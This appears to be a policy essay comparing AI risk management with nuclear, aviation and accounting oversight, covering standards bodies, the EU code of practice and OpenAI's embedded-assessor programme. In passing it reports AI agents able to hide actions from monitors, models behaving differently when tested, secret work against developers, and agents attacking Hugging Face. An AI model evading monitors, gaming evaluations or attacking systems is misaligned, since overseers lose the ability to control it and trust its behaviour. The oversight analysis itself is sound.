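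Unprecedented events are harder to identify. A railway engineer can consult decades of accident records, while public databases of AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, which favour incidents that attracted attention. Even a complete record would be of little help with models that have abilities no earlier model had. Many AI safeguards are also too new for companies to know how often they fail, whereas a manufacturer of pressure valves knows how often its valves stick.

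The tests that supply the risk indicators are uncertain too. Testers may fail to draw out a model's full ability, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the model's score. Engineers usually allow for such uncertainty with a margin, as Holtman's bridge designer did with a safety factor of 3. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a safety margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out.

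After assessing a model's risks separately, someone must decide whether they are tolerable together. A model may slightly increase the risk of a biological attack, noticeably increase fraud and treat some job applicants unfairly. Companies' frameworks usually set out how to judge such risks one at a time, but not what to do when several fall just below their limits. Older industries sometimes let a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another. Few people would accept a higher risk of biological attack in exchange for less fraud, and there is no agreement on which AI risks a company may trade in this way, or on whether a single unacceptable risk should rule out a release.

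Safety standards rank the options for treating a risk. Engineers should first design the danger out, then add guards, and only then rely on warnings and instructions, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. In AI, the closest equivalent to designing out a danger is the York team's first step, keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Early evidence suggests that this can leave a model robustly ignorant of complex subjects in science and engineering, but it works less well against simpler tendencies such as abusive language. Developers can also try to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Current techniques suppress the knowledge in most situations, but determined users can bring it back with clever questions or a little extra training. Safeguards that stop 95 per cent of the added risk on the day of release may therefore stop much less a few months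 later, so the company has to keep measuring them for as long as people use the model.

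## Advising governments and writing standards

Even if an AI company keeps measuring its safeguards, it decides for itself how good they have to be unless a government sets the requirement. Most governments don't know enough about AI to write the rules alone, so they commission scientific reports, hold workshops, appoint outside drafters and rely on committees that write technical standards. Safety professionals can take part in all of this work, but they have much less power as workshop speakers than as members of standards committees.

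### The International AI Safety Report

At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, governments commissioned a shared scientific review of AI, now called the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 countries and several international bodies nominate its advisory panel. The writers have full discretion over the content, but they do not recommend policies. A safety engineer who contributes can influence what officials learn about a method but can't require anyone to use it.

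The report has covered safety engineering since its interim edition, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which had a section on "Risk management and safety engineering". In the first full edition, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, a passage headed "Lessons from other fields" covers audits, redundancy, safety margins and other tools from nuclear safety and biosafety. According to the report, an advantage of the numerical limits that nuclear regulators set is that a publicly accountable body chooses them openly.

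In its chapter on risk management practices, the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists other industries' methods in the same tables as the AI industry's own rather than in a separate passage. The tables are alphabetical, so the bowtie diagram, which oil companies use to plan for major accidents, comes between benchmarks and a technique for polling experts.

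| Method | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | A helpful approach to managing AI risks as a whole | One row in a table, with STPA as an example |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Not yet typical for AI because the risks are hard to quantify | One row, which notes that researchers have adapted it for advanced AI |
| Safety cases | A full paragraph, with a warning that they may miss important dangers | One row, which notes that some companies' frameworks refer to them |
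| Safety of the intended function, which asks whether a system is safe when it works as designed | Particularly relevant to general-purpose AI | Not among the listed ways to reduce risk |

This apparent demotion is partly a sign of success. In 2025, the writers were recommending methods from other industries. By 2026, researchers had tried several of them on AI, so the methods could be counted among AI risk management practices. But the 2026 chapter is less useful as advice. It sets out to describe what people do, so its tables give officials a long list of options and little help choosing among them.

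Bengio and colleagues are blunter about the companies, however, finding that their safety frameworks do not fully align with international risk management standards and, as SaferAI also found, usually set no numerical limits on risk. *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025), published between the two editions, had made a similar criticism.

A few contributors know the older methods well. John McDermid, a specialist in software safety at the University of York, has been a senior adviser since the interim edition. The 32 senior advisers in 2025 also included economists, lawyers and many computer scientists. The report still repeated the advice on risk cases that Feakins and colleagues, also at York, criticised. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led one of the chapters of the 2026 edition, and Simon Mylius, who had tried STPA on frontier AI, was an informal reviewer.

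### Workshops for officials

The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, ran a series of workshops in 2024 on human and organisational factors in AI risk management. *Safety in Context* (National Academies, 2025) records the session of 26 June. The speakers included Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University who had earlier advised the US road safety regulator.

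Cummings argued that people overlook maintenance. An AI system needs constant updates, and somebody has to clean and organise the new data. She also warned against assuming that a system built for one setting will work in another. Her example was the self-driving car company Cruise, which expanded to San Francisco without training its cars enough on articulated buses.

Cummings wanted every organisation whose AI could cause harm to have a chief AI officer who understands the technology and knows which expertise is missing. She also wanted a government body to oversee AI that can injure or kill people. That rule is clear for self-driving cars but much less so for a model without a defined use. She called for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which does much of the American government's work on AI standards, and for more cooperation between NIST and other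 agencies.

The organisers devoted another panel to industries with relatively mature risk management. Mark Peters of Battelle, a research organisation that handles nuclear and biological hazards, suggested adapting nuclear safety frameworks to AI. The other two panellists were more critical of their own fields. David Bates of Harvard cited a study in which one in four hospital patients had suffered harm, so medicine may have as much to learn about safety as it has to teach. Cristina Banks, who studies workplaces at Berkeley, pointed out that rewarding staff for having no accidents may discourage them from reporting any. An AI company that paid bonuses for incident-free launches would run the same risk.

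The workshop's relevance to frontier AI is limited. The speakers talked mostly about organisations that use AI, such as hospitals and call centres, and rarely about the companies that develop the most capable models. All three speakers on the second panel said they were still at the earliest stage of fitting AI into their own risk management. The proceedings record what individual speakers said and make no joint recommendations, so officials had to decide whether to use any of these ideas.

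BCS, the professional body for computing, held a roundtable for the British government's Office for AI, which was consulting on a 2023 white paper (a statement of planned policy). Two of the office's staff attended. According to BCS's *AI Regulation*, the systems engineer Chris Elliott told them to concentrate on hazards, because nobody can easily trace how a risk arises inside a system they can't see into. He also wanted AI to have an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. Ibrahim Habli, one of the York critics of AI safety cases, said the country needed guidance on practice, which professional bodies could provide, rather than more principles.

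The panel also thought "robustness", part of the name of one of the white paper's principles, was not a helpful term. Civil servants decided what to do with the engineers' comments, and when the government answered the consultation in 2024, it kept the principle and the name. This was a small matter, but it shows how little an adviser can do after a government has chosen its approach.

### The EU code of practice

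The European Union gave outsiders considerably more power when it had them draft a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce *systemic risks* (risks to society at large), but leaves most of the detail to the code. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act.

The European Commission appointed the chairs and vice-chairs of several working groups to write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They published a draft, collected comments, revised it and repeated the process. When the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out that March, they were taking comments through an EU survey and holding workshops for AI developers. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025. A press release quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose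 AI code of practice* called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". This description was meant to encourage companies to sign, but it also suggests that they had influenced the rules that would apply to them.

Nine people led the writing of the safety and security chapter. In a statement on the website *AI Act Documents*, they described themselves as "independent AI experts" with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. They were independent of the companies, but most came from the AI field. Some knew the risk management literature well. Marta Ziosi went on to lead the study of open problems in frontier AI risk management, and Markus Anderljung had co-written the Centre for the Governance of AI's work on risk thresholds.

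*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains much that a safety professional would recognise.

| What a company that signs must do | Older practice it resembles |
|---|---|
| Write scenarios for each systemic risk and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be | The scenarios and risk matrices of safety engineering |
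| Leave a safety margin for poor tests and for safeguards that people get around | The bridge designer's safety factor |
| Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise add safeguards and assess the risk again | The risk management cycle common to most industries |
| Separate the people who own a risk from those who monitor the work and those who check it | The division of responsibility in banks |
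| Look for the root cause of a serious incident and for patterns in near misses | Accident investigation |

The chapter is most specific about the duty to assign responsibility for systemic risk. A company meets this duty if, among other things, a committee of its board oversees systemic risk and a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how the company manages it. That executive must not also run research or product development. Samwald and colleagues also list signs of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns. Another duty, which has no obvious parallel in bridge building, is to estimate, for each systemic risk with defined levels, when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached so far.

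The chapter's requirements for risk estimates are much less strict. A company may express a risk as a probability and an amount of damage in euros, or simply call it "moderate". It must then judge whether the risk is acceptable against levels that it proposes and justifies itself. These levels are based mainly on what the model can do, as they already were in companies' frameworks. The drafters adopted the way a well-run bank assigns responsibility for risk, but not the publicly set risk limits that aviation and nuclear regulators use.

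The code's glossary defines "best practice" as whatever the developers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. A practice that every aircraft maker follows, such as keeping a hazard log, is therefore not best practice under the code until AI companies accept it. Companies can still adopt it voluntarily, because the code also accepts other suitable methods, but a safety professional who wants to make it the norm has to convince them.

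By August 2026, 21 organisations had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The number of signatories overstates the code's effect on safety, because the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. It makes little difference whether other signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, have a risk committee for systemic risk.

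Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. Signing the code makes it easier for a company to show compliance, though Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of it. A company that refuses to sign has to prove its compliance in another way.

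The Commission's powers make the drafters' borrowed terms more important. Before August 2026, a safety margin was only something a company promised in its own document. Now an official can ask how large the margin is and why. Judging the answer requires knowing how margins prove inadequate, and someone who has reviewed them for a nuclear regulator will probably notice more than someone who has only read the code. Safety professionals may therefore have more influence as the Commission's employees or contractors than they had while others were drafting the code.

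### How a standard comes about

Under the AI Act, companies may rely on the code only until Europe has a *harmonised standard* on the same subject, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request to support a law. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, so a short passage in a standard can matter more than much longer advice.

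Suppose a British railway engineer thinks AI developers should keep a hazard log from the day they start designing a model. She would like this to be an international standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes AI standards with its sister body for electrical technology, and its procedure is roughly as follows:

1. *Proposal.* She can't propose the standard in her own name, because ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. She joins the British committee that follows ISO's AI work and persuades it to submit the idea.
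2. *Vote to begin.* The countries on ISO's AI committee vote on the proposal. Two thirds of those voting must support it, and several must promise to send experts.
3. *Drafting.* The experts write the text in a working group. They work by consensus, which means they keep negotiating until nobody maintains a serious objection.
4. *Committee comments.* The countries on the committee send in comments, often hundreds of them, and the working group has to respond.
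5. *Enquiry.* All national bodies get 12 weeks to study the full draft and vote. Two thirds of the committee's voting members must approve it, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against.
6. *Publication.* ISO publishes the standard, sometimes after another vote on a final draft. Its members review it at least every five years.

Developing a standard typically takes about three years. In that time, an engineer's clear sentence about hazard logs may become a recommendation to "consider appropriate documentation" because nobody objected to that wording.

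The European bodies CEN and CENELEC follow similar steps through a joint committee on AI, and can also adopt an international standard as a European one. Their process differs mainly at the start, when the European Commission can request a standard to support a law, and at the end, when larger countries have more weight in the final vote. Once CEN and CENELEC approve a standard, national bodies must withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. The Commission then checks the text and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it its legal effect.

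National standards bodies decide who sits on their committees and whom they send to international meetings. They generally accept people from companies, universities, public agencies and consumer groups. They neither require safety engineers to have a background in AI nor test AI specialists on their knowledge of safety engineering.

### A catalogue written for copying

The AI Standards Lab, a small research group, found a way for contributors to help the committees without each needing a seat. Its *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) is a long catalogue of what can go wrong with general-purpose models and what developers can do about it. The entries are written so that a committee can copy them directly into a standard or a code of practice. Koen Holtman, who wrote the 2020 paper on safety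 cultures, was a co-author.

They put the catalogue in the public domain, so anyone may copy it without naming them. They avoided wording that might belong to someone else and left out instructions about when to use a measure. For example, an entry on documenting training data explains what the practice is and what it achieves, but does not tell a developer to do it. A committee can then agree on the description quickly and spend its time debating who has to follow the practice.

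Gipiškis and colleagues place the catalogue within the usual risk management cycle, mainly as a checklist for finding dangers. They warn that it is incomplete and recommend also hiring experienced specialists, who can connect a new situation with past incidents.

They consider deciding what risk is acceptable the hardest step because it requires both technical and moral judgment. They think a company's engineers and managers should not make the moral judgment alone. In a mature industry, an engineer can often look up the answer in a standard that lawmakers have approved. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose AI, and the catalogue does not propose one.

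Its influence is hard to establish because the public domain licence allows a committee to copy entries word for word without acknowledgment. The researchers deliberately gave up credit for a better chance of being useful, a sensible choice if the goal is safer standards.

### Time, company influence and fixed purposes

The catalogue saves committee members some drafting, but they still have to attend the meetings. ISO does not pay its experts. Their employers usually cover their time and travel, and some national bodies also charge a fee to take part. For a large AI company, having one employee on a committee is a minor expense. A small research group has to decide whether another meeting is worth a week of someone's salary, and a retired process safety engineer has to give up evenings over several years.

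This favours companies even if everyone follows the rules. A developer with offices in ten countries can seek seats on ten national committees, and its employees may know the technology better than anyone else in the room. It is hard to tell how far this changes the standards, because committees draft mostly in private. Companies also have good reasons to take part, since a committee without them might write requirements nobody can meet. Other industries have the same problem. At the British roundtable, a consultant said safety measures for farm robots seemed to depend on what insurers would accept rather than on any objective measure.

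Delays in writing standards are easier to demonstrate. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the AI Act by the end of April 2025, and they missed the deadline. AI kept advancing in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At that rate, a standard that took three years to write would be finished when AI systems were very different from those it was designed for.

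The Commission's request also shows how standards suit products with a fixed purpose. It concerned the Act's "high-risk" systems, many of which the Act identifies by their use, such as screening job applicants or marking exams. A committee can work out how such a system might fail and whom it would hurt. The underlying model has no fixed use, which is the problem Khlaaf raised about hazard analysis.

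The same difficulty affects safety of the intended function, the road vehicle method that the 2025 edition described as particularly relevant to AI. Engineers can use it to check whether a lane-keeping system is safe when every part works as designed, because they know the system should keep the car in its lane. The method is appealing for AI because a general-purpose model can also cause harm while working as designed. But a committee would first have to specify the model's intended function, and "answering questions" is too vague to test.

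### Whether standards could come too early

These obstacles are an argument for better funding and faster committees, but some people would welcome the delay because they worry that a detailed standard would lock in immature methods. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

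Technical rules can go out of date. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. Developers have since learned to improve models by having them do more computing when they answer a question, which a training threshold does not count. AI tests go out of date too. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, so a standard that had fixed a particular test in 2024 could now pass a model that behaves well only during the test.

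Supporters of early standards can reply, as the York team did about safety cases, that developers can keep hazard logs and name risk owners without waiting for new science. In their catalogue, Gipiškis and colleagues treat the sources of risk as established knowledge but label some of the measures against them "experimental". This fits the Commission's definition of the state of the art, which covers accepted good practice but not necessarily research at an experimental stage. A committee could therefore require developers to work through a list of known dangers now, and wait before telling them exactly how to treat each one.

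Standards about process are the better approach, but they are easy to satisfy on paper. A company can fill in a hazard log as carelessly as BAE Systems prepared the Nimrod's safety case, and Habli warned the British roundtable that a certificate does not always mean competence. When a standard prescribes a particular test, outsiders at least have a result to examine.

The code deals with the dilemma by leaving more room for change. Its drafters say that new methods deserve wider adoption if they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, and a company must review its own framework at least once a year. This avoids locking in a poor method, but companies can use the flexibility to defend a weaker one. The Commission must then decide whether a new method is as safe as the old one, often with less information than the company that proposed it.

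## Auditors and assessors inside AI companies

A regulator that judges a company by its documents depends on what the company chose to write down. The American nuclear regulator therefore keeps its own inspectors in the plants. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders into their companies as well. These *embedded assessors* work for a third-party evaluator but inside the AI company, with continuing access to some of its systems and staff.

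### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. They live nearby and have an office on the site. On an ordinary day they might read the night shift's log, sit in on the morning meeting and watch a crew test a pump. Most are engineers. The NRC trains them in classrooms and on control-room simulators, and they must satisfy a board of examiners before they inspect alone. After several years, the NRC moves them to another plant so that they don't start to see one crew's habits as normal.

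Nuclear plant owners pay for inspections through fees to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress requires to recover nearly all of its budget this way. The NRC sets the fees and employs the inspectors, so an owner can't choose a more lenient inspector or dismiss a strict one.

Federal rules give a resident inspector immediate access to the plant, equivalent to a regular employee's, once she has shown identification and followed the rules on security and radiation. The owner must also make sure nobody warns the staff she is coming. When she finds a problem, the NRC grades its seriousness by colour, from green to red. A bad grade brings more inspections, and in the worst cases the NRC can keep a reactor shut until it is satisfied with the repairs.

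Inspectors can still miss things. The NRC had inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio the whole time that leaking acid was eating through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. When workers discovered the hole in 2002, only a thin metal lining still held back the cooling water.

### The industry's own inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) belongs to the plant owners, who founded it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. In the Live Science opinion piece *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, writes that public support for nuclear energy fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979. One owner's accident had hurt all the others, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors.

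The owners pay for INPO through membership dues. Every two years or so, INPO sends a team to each plant for a couple of weeks. Some team members are INPO staff, and others run reactors for a different owner and return to that job afterwards. INPO grades the plant and keeps its report confidential, but the chief executives of the other owners hear the grade, and the industry's mutual insurer considers it when setting premiums.

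INPO can't shut down a reactor, and embarrassing a plant's owner doesn't always lead to improvement. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's directors, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

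Bhardwaj proposes something like INPO for AI companies, in which they would assess each other's models before release and independent third parties would check that they kept their agreements. He accepts that industry bodies can turn into cartels or public relations exercises, and he thinks private regulation works only within a wider system of transparency, verification and public authority. The Peach Bottom case supports this view, since INPO's letter worked only after the regulator had closed the plant.

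The comparison has a weakness that he doesn't discuss. In 1979, most nuclear plants belonged to electricity companies with regional monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could take home a useful technique from a plant in Georgia without that plant losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, so they would be very reluctant to let a rival's employee near an unreleased model. They would need assessors who don't work for a competitor.

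### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the AI industry should slow down. He committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day that evaluators with "employee-like access" were a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same.

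This is very close to the NRC's rule, which also bases an inspector's access on that of a regular employee. The main difference is that the companies made their promises voluntarily, so Altman could change his mind, while a plant owner who locks out an inspector breaks federal law.

OpenAI had just finished a small trial of the idea. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Both could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They were accompanied at all times on site and used OpenAI devices that stayed there. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the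 evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

The two researchers found several flaws in three weeks, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, which a resident inspector would have done.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase of its programme. Transluce examines how AI systems behave and how well others test them, and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The assignments in the table come from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, which the AI blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

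| Organisation | What it assesses | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, then two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader second assessment depends on further agreement |
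| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | About six weeks, with a longer assessment intended for early 2027; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the inside of the model | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo's team of six, working for four months, puts in as much time as two resident inspectors at a nuclear plant do in a year, so it is not especially small by nuclear standards. But the inspectors will still be at the plant the following year and can see whether the plant has made a promised repair and whether a problem has come back. Apollo's team will have left by then unless OpenAI renews the agreement.

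All four organisations come from the AI field. The staff listed on Apollo Research's website have titles such as "Head of Research" and "Member of Technical Staff". These titles don't show previous jobs, and one of these people may well have worked in a refinery, but OpenAI did not choose any of the four organisations for its knowledge of refineries or reactors.

### What the assessors may see and say

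OpenAI offers the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the assignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Outside testers used to get much less. A few years ago, many could only put questions to a nearly finished model, sometimes for less than a week.

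Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo's assessors may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, endangers security or exposes intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

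Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo assessor over lunch that alerts from a monitoring system went unread all weekend. If the engineer isn't on OpenAI's approved list, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss it in any depth. If he is, she may publish what he told her only if OpenAI formally confirms it or she can establish it another way, such as from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, though the engineer has probably stopped talking by then. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its findings, which is better than the terms of the summer trial.

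Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing". METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had agreed to something narrower.

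OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A spokesperson added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. This is a fair defence of a pilot project, but it doesn't explain how assessors with an approved list of contacts have employee-like access, since ordinary employees can ask colleagues questions without permission.

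thezvi welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but he makes the most important criticism of its scope. None of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A resident inspector spends much of her time on exactly this. Anyone can read the procedure for restarting a pump, and she is there to see whether the crew follows it. Outsiders would very much like to know whether OpenAI's staff keep to its rules for training runs in a busy week.

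### The dismissals of October 2026

After the promise but before the programme, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face that summer. Korbak had also been the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had allowed to examine its records.

Both sides agree that communication with outsiders played a part. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added, in a post reproduced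 in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He thinks the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni was told in his final call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

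OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the breach of trust was significant and went beyond what the researchers' letter described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In the same statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, they promised to go ahead with the outside assessors. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no further details of what the three had done.

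An outsider can't tell which of these accounts is right. Companies have secrets that a conscientious employee might mishandle, and they often have good reasons not to discuss a dismissal in public. But a company that wanted to get rid of three critics could say the same things OpenAI said. Even if OpenAI was entirely in the right, an employee who saw three colleagues lose their jobs after talking to evaluators will think carefully before telling an Apollo assessor about the unread alerts. Wang made this point herself. Boise State Public Radio reports that Korbak called the later programme a quiet retreat from an "awkward overpromise".

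Federal law forbids nuclear plant owners from punishing employees for telling the NRC about safety problems, and the NRC can fine owners who break this law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 gives similar protection to certain AI employees who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities, or to the right people inside the company. METR is a private non-profit, so conversations with its staff appear to fall outside that protection. Embedded assessors depend on such conversations, and a company could protect them without a new law by promising in the assessors' contracts not to punish staff for what they tell the assessors.

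### A standards body owned by the companies

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of late September, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or in early 2027.

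The AI companies modelled their planned body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that licenses American stockbrokers, inspects their firms and can fine them or ban them from the business. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and the US government's Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight for their own body too. Citing other press reports, Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order won too little support within the Trump administration. The companies went ahead without the government, so their body would lack the public authority that backs FINRA and that backed INPO at Peach Bottom. Nobody has set out what the new body could do to a company that fails its standards.

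It would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, which may matter most for safety professionals. There is no generally accepted qualification for auditing a frontier AI company. Whoever writes the first one could exclude former resident inspectors by requiring candidates to design an experiment that catches a model cheating, or exclude almost everyone at METR and Apollo by requiring ten years' experience of inspecting hazardous plants.

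The names under discussion suggest which kind of qualification is more likely. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) lists the former White House advisers Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg as possible leaders. The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. The candidates come from politics, investment and AI research, and none is known for keeping a plant or an aircraft safe. Barnes's appointment would also raise the question of who decides whether METR qualifies.

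Membership would probably also be narrower than INPO's, which included every owner of an American nuclear plant. Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape the first round of assessments. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. If a company that had stayed outside had a serious accident, the members would share the blame even though they had no chance to inspect it. One person who had worked with an earlier industry group doubted whether such bodies solve anything, observing that companies and politicians sometimes create a new organisation to respond to public worry.

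### The White House accord and state laws

Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the Trump administration and six companies. The others are Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that by 31 December 2026 each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and a committee of its board should aim to meet to review compliance.

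The auditor may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. An experienced auditor can still help a company see where its controls are vague, but an inexperienced one may end up checking the company against whatever the company writes down in January.

Corporate accounting already uses controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. American listed companies have had to work this way since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's accounting firm had earned more from advising the company than from auditing it. The Act therefore barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and it created a public board to inspect the auditors.

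AI companies have auditors but do not yet have these protections. OpenAI presents its four embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the accord. Yet Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but accountants cannot audit books they helped prepare, and the same rule would be sensible here.

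As CNA describes it, the December agreement sets no qualifications for the auditor, so a company could apparently hire METR, an accounting firm or a team of retired reactor inspectors. An accounting firm would know how to test whether people follow a control but would need help understanding its purpose.

Lawmakers in Illinois and California have also taken up audits. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed in September 2025, which also protects some AI employees, instead requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. As signed, the law did not require developers to use outside evaluators, so a company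 could comply by stating that it had used none.

California can still act after an incident. The state sued OpenAI in the week of the company's November announcement, and Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit may uncover records that no assessor was allowed to see, but by then the harm those records might have helped prevent has already happened.

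### Money, secrets and small numbers

The AI companies' assessors are less protected from the influence of company money than the NRC's inspectors are. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that METR receives computing credits from the AI companies it works with. Other outside researchers also rely on the companies for computing power. An evaluator that writes a harsh report may wait longer the next time it requests access. Even without a threat, an organisation with 30 staff and only one or two large AI companies willing to admit it will recognise how much it has to lose.

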